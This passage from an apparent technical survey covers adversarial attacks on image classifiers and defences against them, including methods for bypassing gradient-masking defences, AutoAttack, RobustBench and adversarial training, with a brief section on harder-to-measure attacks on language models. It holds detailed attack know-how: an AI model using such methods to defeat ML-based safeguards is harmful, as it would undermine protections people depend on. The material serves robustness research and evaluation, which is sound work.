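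Another detector looked for unusual values along the directions in which MNIST digits vary least. Adversarial examples stood out only because the border pixels of real MNIST digits are almost always exactly zero and the attacks had made them slightly grey. On CIFAR-10 the difference disappeared. A third detector flagged images whose activations in the last hidden layer were far from those of the training images. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical by this measure than the images they came from.

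The most resistant detector switched off random neurons, ran the image through the network repeatedly and flagged it if the answers varied. It caught 60% of the adversarial examples from the first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for it, and would have looked like a success if they had stopped there. They traced the attack's failure to their loss function, which was hard to optimise because it depended on probabilities instead of scores. They then averaged a score-based loss over many copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and evaded the detector 98% of the time. The required change to the image grew from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where people could begin to notice it, and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where they still could not.

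### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked at every defence accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. There were nine, and seven depended on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defence itself spoils the gradient. They described three kinds and a way around each:

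- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds the pixel values. The attacker runs the defence unchanged but, when computing the gradient, replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation. If the step returns nearly the same image it received, the attacker can simply pretend that it does nothing.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices. The attacker averages over many runs. This is expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle.
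- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence chains many computations together, for example in a loop that cleans the image before classifying it. The attacker can search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, which avoids computing a gradient through the loop.

Thermometer encoding shows how shattering works. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row the same, so the gradient there is zero. The designers' own attack on this encoding left a CIFAR-10 network with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

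The table gives the results for all seven defences, without adversarial training, at the budgets their designers chose. The figures are for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, except Defense-GAN's, which is for MNIST.

| Defence | What it does | Gradients | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
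| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by the distances to their neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random neurons | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards one that a generative model considers likely | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from a generative model | Vanishing | 55% |

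Athalye and colleagues counted six of these defences as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. The designers' own tests had often been weak. Tests of stochastic activation pruning had used only a single gradient step. The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but such an attack reduced their classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

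Ordinary test results can reveal the problem. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, and many steps should do at least as well as one. Athalye and colleagues therefore listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack works better than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
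- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding had shown the second sign before anyone broke it. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67% on images built against a different network. The new attack reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below the claimed figure.

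### The 2019 checklist

Papernot, who had proposed distillation as a defence, and Carlini, who had broken it, both contributed to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). They and their colleagues set out how to test a defence and kept the document open for revision. A paper should state a precise threat model, and an attack that exceeds the stated budget does not count as a break. Like cryptographers, designers must assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They may keep a secret only if they can replace it easily and the attacker cannot work it out from queries. Fresh random numbers for every image meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

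Testing a defence requires, above all, an adaptive attack, which is one designed with full knowledge of that defence. Existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because their inventors tuned them to earlier defences. Random testing cannot replace an attacker either. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Much of the checklist consists of routine tests for the warning signs. Researchers should plot the attack's success rate against the perturbation budget until the attack always succeeds, check that doubling the number of steps doesn't help, and try both gradient-free attacks and attacks transferred from a similar model. They should also publish their code and trained networks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them.

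In the first item of their checklist, Carlini and colleagues told readers not to follow the list mindlessly. They warned that a useless defence could pass every item and that some of the strongest known defences failed some of them.

### Thirteen more defences

Testing became more thorough. Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this had made the newer defences sound. Before seeing any results, they picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, each based on a different idea. Their attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

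Breaking these defences required no new techniques. Many of the designers had tested their defence with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without adjusting the attack to the new defence. Others used a loss that an attack could maximise without fooling the classifier. Several combined their idea with adversarial training but got less robustness than adversarial training gives alone, because the attack they trained against often failed to find adversarial examples.

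Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the original papers had. They stayed close to ordinary gradient descent, attacked the whole defence where they could, and otherwise concentrated on the one or two parts that mattered. Against several detectors, they altered an image until its activations inside the network matched those of a real image from another class, which left the detector little to distinguish the two by. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Researchers later tested defended Go programs in the same way, by training new attackers against each defence.

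### AutoAttack

A month later, Croce and Hein (2020) presented an automatic test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had noticed that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get the evaluation wrong, and they blamed the need to tune attacks by hand. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the classifier as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds.

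Two of the four use Auto-PGD, the version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. It checks its progress at set points, and if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step and continues from the best image so far. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

−(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

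where z_y is the score of the correct label. Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies the top and bottom equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so the trick behind distillation has no effect on it. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.

The other two attacks came from earlier papers. FAB looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, using the network's scores but no gradients. The table shows how each attack did on 49 deterministic networks from published papers.

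| Attack | What it adds | Networks on which it beat the published evaluation | Worst shortfall against the best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | The standard loss, with no step size to tune | 21 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with the new loss | Immunity to the scale of the scores | 45 | Under 12 points |
| FAB | A search for the smallest change | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | A search without gradients | 17, including all 9 on MNIST | 70 points |

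Using a variety of attacks matters because every attack except the one with the new loss failed badly on at least one network. On one CIFAR-10 network, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 79.7%, while the attack with the new loss reduced it to 41.2%. The network's scores were so large that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant made the cross-entropy attack much more effective.

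Together, the four attacks reduced accuracy below the originally reported figure for 48 of the 49 networks. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for 8. On the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also tested nine cases of randomised defences, averaging over the randomness, and found lower accuracy than reported in all nine.

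Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as the minimum test for a new defence, so its success does not contradict Tramèr and colleagues. A network that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it, and AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of one of the thirteen defences. That defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the output change erratically and the gradients unreliable. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Just running Square Attack 30 times from different random starts, instead of once, reduced it to 7.4%.

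### RobustBench

That last result comes from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. By 2021 the leaderboard listed more than 120 evaluations and offered more than 80 of the networks for download. It fixes the perturbation budgets at 8/255 under L-infinity and 0.5 under L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 under L-infinity for ImageNet. Separate rankings cover ordinary damage such as blur and noise.

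To enter, researchers must have a public paper and share the trained network, though the organisers may temporarily list an entry as unverified. The network must meet three conditions: its gradients are generally not zero, it makes no random choices, and it runs no optimisation loop when it classifies an image. These conditions correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient, which they exclude. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that don't meet them usually only make gradient attacks harder, and that no standard test for such defences is reliable.

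The leaderboard also accepts adaptive attacks. If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished, the software marks the result as possibly unreliable. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard then shows the lowest accuracy found so far.

These rules make the rankings more trustworthy but narrower. They exclude randomised defences, even effective ones, although one way to prove robustness relies on randomness. A high rank is also weak evidence of robustness to changes outside the chosen norm, such as patches, and Croce and colleagues say that it does not guarantee safety in use. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) partly addresses this by ranking defences against several types of attack at once, including colour shifts and small movements of pixels. It keeps the same three conditions, so it excludes the same defences.

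### Minimum-norm ensembles

Testing at a single perturbation budget also doesn't show how defences compare at other budgets. One network may be more robust than another at 8/255 but less robust at a slightly larger budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Frontiers* that such reversals are common. When they moved the L2 budget away from RobustBench's value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models they ranked moved by at least two places.

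They propose measuring the whole curve of accuracy against budget with minimum-norm attacks. As in AttackBench, their reference is the smallest change that any attack in a large pool finds for each image, and they call the resulting curve the attack frontier. Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they build an ensemble that needs less. At each step, they give more computation to whichever attack moves the ensemble furthest toward the frontier per extra pass through the network. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 passes, because running them for longer rarely finds a smaller change.

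Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 defences not used to build them. Under L2, an ensemble limited to 4,000 passes per image matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. The advantage was smaller under L-infinity, where the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10. The ensembles also cover changes to a small number of pixels, a kind of attack for which RobustBench has no ranking.

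One way to rank defences without choosing a budget is to compare each network's accuracy curve with the best accuracy that any network in the set achieves at each budget. This comparison is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure accuracy. If a new defence defeats all of them in the same way, its curve will look excellent, and someone will still have to design an attack for it.

### Newer problems that are harder to score

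Testing has improved, but there is still no satisfactory defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the defences that survive adaptive attacks have serious drawbacks, and finds none that is robust in practice, offers guarantees and scales.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini and Tramèr, who had led much of the earlier work on breaking defences, expect the next decade of research on adversarial robustness to go worse than the last. *Position* describes robustness to small image perturbations as a toy problem that remains largely unsolved, even though attacks were easy to define and test. The attacker's goal was a wrong label, a number limited the size of the perturbation, and a computer could check each result. Researchers could also optimise attacks automatically, and those attacks found worse failures than people did by hand.

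Research has since moved to language models, where Rando and colleagues find most of these advantages missing. The aim is usually to stop a model from producing harmful text, but harm has no formal definition. Any input may count as an attack, so there is no equivalent of epsilon. Gradients are much less useful because text is discrete. When the paper was written, human experts still found the strongest attacks. Researchers often use another model to judge the results, and that judge can be wrong or open to attack. A model that refuses every request would pass a safety test but be useless, so researchers must also measure usefulness, which depends on what each user wants. Companies may change a model without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

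The history of image defences supports this argument as a claim about how well researchers can measure progress. Researchers repeatedly overestimated robustness even when a computer could check every answer, and they discovered this because others could run a stronger attack on the same network under the same limit on changes to the image. This history does not show that every newer system is less secure than an image classifier.

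## Training on adversarial examples

Both of the ICLR 2018 defences that held up used adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacks generated against it. Nearly all the networks now ranked highly for robustness use some version of it.

### The mixed objective of 2014

Szegedy and colleagues had tried training on a mixture of ordinary and altered images, but every altered image required a slow L-BFGS search. The fast gradient sign method made the idea practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to minimise

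α · J(x, y) + (1 − α) · J(x + ε · sign(g), y),

where J is the loss and g its gradient, as before, and α is 0.5, so that ordinary and altered images count equally. They computed the altered images afresh from the current weights at every step. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this cut a maxout network's error rate on fast-gradient images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2% or more.

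Adversarial training also reduced the error rate on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to 0.78% with a larger network. However, the network remained overconfident, assigning an average probability of 81.4% to its wrong answers on altered digits.

For a linear classifier with labels y = ±1, the effect of the worst perturbation has an exact formula. The attack reduces the margin y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training minimises the average of

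log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

Training on adversarial examples resembles an ordinary penalty on large weights, but its effect fades once the margin comfortably exceeds ε‖w‖₁, whereas an ordinary penalty persists. The difference is large in practice. When Goodfellow and colleagues put an ordinary penalty on the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of their ε, left the network with an error rate of over 5% on its training set.

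### Why training on one step can fail

In a deep network, the fast gradient sign method only approximates the worst perturbation, and training against it lowers the loss at just one altered point per image. Training can do this by bending the loss surface. For example, the loss might be 0.1 at the original image, rise to 3 halfway to the altered one, and fall back to 0.1 there. A single step of size ε jumps over the peak and lands where the loss is low, while an attack that takes small steps stops at the peak and fools the network.

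Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a large ε had no robustness to projected gradient descent and did poorly even on unaltered images. They attributed this to the one-step attack producing a narrow range of images, which a network can learn to handle without becoming robust to anything else. When ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step finds nearly the same images as many steps, so training on one-step attacks works and takes less computation.

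### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues therefore started from the property they wanted and wrote it as a single optimisation problem:

minimise over θ: E over (x, y) of [max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss, and S for the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those with an L-infinity norm of at most ε. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, and the defender the outer minimization. Statisticians had studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on it. But an attack finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so a low loss during training does not prove that no such perturbation exists.

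The training loop runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
3. Run projected gradient descent from there, with the weights fixed, to raise the loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step against it.
5. Repeat with the next batch, generating new attacks against the updated network.

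"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used a 40-step attack to train its MNIST classifier. For CIFAR-10 it used a 7-step attack that could change each pixel by up to two brightness levels per step and eight in total. It did not restart the attack within a batch, because each image would get a new random starting point the next time it came up in training.

Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. A small example shows why this is valid. Suppose the network has one weight θ, the attacker chooses one number δ, and the loss is 2θδ − δ². The attacker's best choice is δ = θ, so the worst-case loss is θ², and its slope is 2θ. Differentiating the original loss with respect to θ while holding δ fixed gives 2δ, which is also 2θ because δ = θ. The slopes match because the loss is flat in δ at its maximum,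 so the attacker's response to a tiny change in θ does not affect the slope.

Danskin's theorem extends this to general losses, including cases where the maximum lies on the edge of the budget. It requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. The loss of a neural network usually has kinks, and projected gradient descent finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply. The worst-case loss nevertheless fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

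Network size mattered more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, because a boundary that keeps every point within ε of an image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images. Small networks that could learn MNIST with ordinary training predicted the same digit for every image under adversarial training, while larger ones reached a lower worst-case loss.

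The results for CIFAR-10 were much weaker than the 89.3% accuracy that the MNIST network kept under the strongest attack.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network, ε = 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Transfer from an ordinarily trained copy, 7 steps | 86.0% |
| Transfer from a separately trained robust copy, 7 steps | 64.2% |
| White-box, 1 step | 56.1% |
| White-box, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box, 20 steps | 45.8% |

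Later attacks lowered these figures only slightly. AutoAttack put the MNIST network at about 88.5% and the CIFAR-10 network at about 44.0%.

### TRADES

The min-max objective trains only on altered images, so it has no setting for how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error into two parts. One is the share of images it gets wrong anyway. The other is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

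minimise loss(x, y) + β · max over x′ within ε of x of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)).

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the labels, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary images. The second term does not use the label and rewards giving the same answer for every perturbation within the budget, even if that answer is wrong.

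A larger β puts more weight on consistency but does not always increase robustness. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tried several values on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Raising β from 2 to 3 lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.21% to 94.35% and raised robust accuracy from 71.22% to 71.31%. At β = 6, ordinary accuracy fell to 93.07% and robust accuracy to 70.69%.

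### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declined, while robust accuracy on the training images continued to rise. Long training does little harm to most ordinary networks, even after they fit every training image. Stopping plain adversarial training near the peak gave about the same robustness as almost all the existing methods meant to improve on it.

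Many researchers now set aside some training images, attack them after every pass through the data, and keep the version of the network that does best on them. Goodfellow and colleagues used a similar rule in 2014, when they noticed that error on attacked validation digits kept changing after ordinary validation error levelled off.

### Cheaper training and its sudden collapse

Each attack step requires another gradient computation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* that adversarial training can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that one step can be enough if it starts from a random point within the budget. In six minutes, they trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 45% accuracy under projected gradient descent at 8/255.

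Training on one-step attacks sometimes failed abruptly. Within a single pass through the data, accuracy under iterated attacks could drop to almost zero while accuracy under the one-step attack stayed high. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, involves the same bent loss surface described earlier. The training loss doesn't reveal it because it measures only performance against the one-step attack.

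Larger budgets make a collapse more likely. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a one-step method called N-FGSM with ten-step training on CIFAR-100 at four budgets. At the three smaller budgets, N-FGSM's robust accuracy was about one percentage point lower. At the largest, it was zero in every run, compared with 4.13% for ten-step training.

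Collapse was still a problem in November 2026. The one-step method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) collapsed in about half of its runs without a safeguard that monitors training. With the safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a small CIFAR-10 network averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.46 points above the strongest published fast method. Only multi-step training did better in the comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

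### Why robustness needs more data

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed that a task can be easy to learn accurately but much harder to learn robustly. In their simplest model, each input has d values. Each value is +1 for one class or −1 for the other, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The learner flips the signs of the training examples from the second class, then averages all the examples to get the weights of a linear classifier.

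With d = 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and σ = 3, a classifier trained on a single example gives new inputs from the first class an average score of about 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 530, so the score almost never has the wrong sign. But the weights also contain the noise from that one example, and their absolute values sum to about 7,760. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can therefore lower the score by 3,880, which makes it negative more than 90% of the time. Averaging nine examples cuts the noise in the weights to a third. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 1,790, which leaves it around 1,280 on average and almost always positive.

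If σ grows with the fourth root of d, one example still suffices for accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly as √d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can improve on this growth by more than a logarithmic factor. In a second model, however, where each value is either +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds its inputs can be robust after one example. This may partly explain why robustness is so much easier to achieve on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, than on CIFAR-10.

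Extra images for adversarial training do not need human labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Yair Carmon and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, had it label 500,000 similar images from a larger collection, and ran adversarial training on both sets. Robust accuracy was more than five percentage points above the best earlier results. Some of the labels were wrong, but the network still learned from the added images to keep its answers steady under small changes.

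Later groups replaced the collected images with images generated by diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in each batch while training a vision transformer, and tested the model against a 40-step attack.

| Share of generated images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
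| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Extra training images probably help transformers more than convolutional networks, because transformers need more data. But the benefit is also large for WideResNet-28-10, a common convolutional design. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports that TRADES without extra images gave this network 84.33% ordinary accuracy and 55.19% under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues quote 92.44% and 67.31% for the same design trained with generated images. The two training recipes differed in other ways, so not all of the twelve-point gain in robustness comes from the data.

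### The 2024 scaling study

By 2024 the best networks were large and trained on tens of millions of generated images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go. They trained convolutional networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted the formula

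loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Better images lowered both B and E. The fitted formula also predicted the loss well on two sets of images that they had left out of the fit.

According to the formula, the previous record-holding network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total computation, beat it by about one point. With more computation, the study's largest network reached 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 93.68% on ordinary images.

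The formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect data. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. This extrapolates almost a billionfold beyond the study's largest run, so the 90% figure is a rough estimate.

A second experiment independently supported a ceiling on robust accuracy. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network, and were correct about 64% of the time. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had removed the original object or, in 39% of these cases, produced a recognisable object of another class. Excluding these 727 images raises the network's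 robust accuracy to 79.49%.

The sample is small and not impartial, since three researchers judged images from their own study. Still, the result undermines the assumption that every image within the 8/255 budget keeps its label. It also suggests that 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target on this benchmark.

### The best results as of late 2026

These are the highest robust accuracies for adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack. All of them are for L-infinity budgets.

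| Dataset and budget | Network | Parameters | Published | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | About 365 million | June 2024 | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 vision transformer | About 300 million | 2025 | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g vision transformer | 1 billion | January 2024 | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | About 200 million | June 2024 | 62.12% |

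The two MeanSparse networks still led RobustBench in July 2026, when its newest entries dated from 2024. The ViT-g was not among the leaderboard's ImageNet entries. Wang and colleagues trained it on more than a billion captioned web images, using two stages to reduce computation. The first and longer stage used small images and one-step attacks, and the second used full-sized images and three-step attacks. In a trial with a smaller network, shrinking the images in the first stage cut its computation by 75% and robust accuracy by only two points.

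Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) introduced *MeanSparse*, a change made to a network after training. The method records the average of each internal feature over the training set and replaces values close to that average with the average itself. The idea is that small variations near the average carry little information about the label but give an attacker something to use. Applied to Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, it raised robust accuracy by 1.57 points, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy.

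The new operation has a gradient of zero wherever it replaces a value, so part of the 1.57-point gain could come from making gradient-based attacks less effective. Shattered gradients similarly made earlier defences look stronger than they were. AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradients, but this does not rule out the problem. The underlying 73.71% does not depend on the operation.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, from September 2026, reports a higher CIFAR-10 figure, 76.63% at 8/255, without adversarial training. Its network makes random choices as it runs, and the test used a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random runs. RobustBench excludes randomised networks because standard tests of them are unreliable, so the figure is not comparable with those in the table.

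### The cost in ordinary accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues (2018) built a toy problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features follows a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

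With d = 10,000 weak features, each with mean ηy where η = 0.03, any single one is almost useless. But their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 can move the weak features' means from ηy to −ηy, and their average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The attack hardly changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

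Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off applies to every classifier. If the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 19%. The weak features are an early version of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues later studied in photographs.

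Real images may not be like this. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images with different labels. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair differed by about 0.21 in L-infinity norm, nearly seven times the usual budget of 8/255. There is therefore a classifier that labels all of these images correctly and is constant within the budget around each one, so the trade-off must come from how researchers train networks. This argument applies only to the images in the dataset and doesn't show how much data a network would need to learn such a classifier. The invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study also suggest that a classifier constant within 8/255 would sometimes label images differently from people.

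In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Tianyu Pang and colleagues attributed the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to the way robustness is defined. They argued that the usual objective requires a network's probabilities to stay constant within the perturbation budget, even where the true label probabilities change.

Adding generated images to the training data raised ordinary and robust accuracy together, which supports the view that much of the trade-off between them is avoidable. But no one has eliminated it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows how many percentage points lower the RobustBench networks' ordinary accuracy was on average.

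| Dataset and budget | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to an ordinary network of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 |

The last column is the better measure of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary networks often have newer designs. It is imprecise, since about half of the comparisons use a related design instead of the exact one. For CIFAR-100, exact matches alone give a gap of 14.0 points. The leading networks do better than the average, but the CIFAR-10 leader is still 5.9 points behind the best ordinary network, and the Swin-L that leads RobustBench on ImageNet is 12.2 points behind.

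Direct comparisons are consistent with these figures. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), three ImageNet transformers reached 80% to 83% accuracy with ordinary training, about ten points more than with adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports 54.1% ordinary accuracy and 25.2% robust accuracy for a small network, PreActResNet-18, after adversarial training with a method from 2020. Bunzel reports 72.9% ordinary accuracy for a network of the same design after ordinary training.

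### Other norms and larger budgets

Adversarial training protects a classifier against the kinds of perturbation it was trained on, but others may still fool it. For CIFAR-10, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5 each allow perturbations that the other excludes. Changing every value in an image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74, well over the L2 budget. The L2 budget allows an attacker to change one value by half its range, which is about 16 times the L-infinity limit.

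The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples learned to threshold the pixels in its first layer. With a perturbation budget of ε = 0.3, a black pixel (0) can rise only to 0.3 and a white pixel (1) can fall only to 0.7, so a threshold between those values removes the perturbation. Accuracy fell sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3, and at 0.5 an attacker can turn any digit into a uniformly grey square.

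In tests with projected gradient descent, the network also seemed to resist L2 changes of up to 4.5. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Lukas Schott and colleagues tried attacks that do not need gradients and found the network highly vulnerable to much smaller L2 changes. It was less robust than a network with no defence when the attacker could change only a few pixels but by any amount.

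Training against one kind of attack sometimes protects against others. Wang and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks only against L-infinity attacks, but the networks outperformed earlier ones trained the same way by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. Scionis and colleagues warn that networks robust to faint changes across a whole image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels.

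Training with a larger budget extends the protection, but robust accuracy falls sharply. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, ten-step training gave a small CIFAR-10 network 46.95% robust accuracy at the smallest of four budgets and 11.48% at the largest. Networks can also be trained against several norms at once, but Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh (2019) found in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that these networks were less robust to each kind of attack than networks trained against that kind alone.

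## Proving that no small perturbation can change the answer

The robust accuracies given so far are upper limits, because a stronger attack might fool a network on more images. A certificate is a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a particular image. For a classifier f, an image x and a budget ε, it establishes that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within ε of x,

including all the images that no attack has tried.

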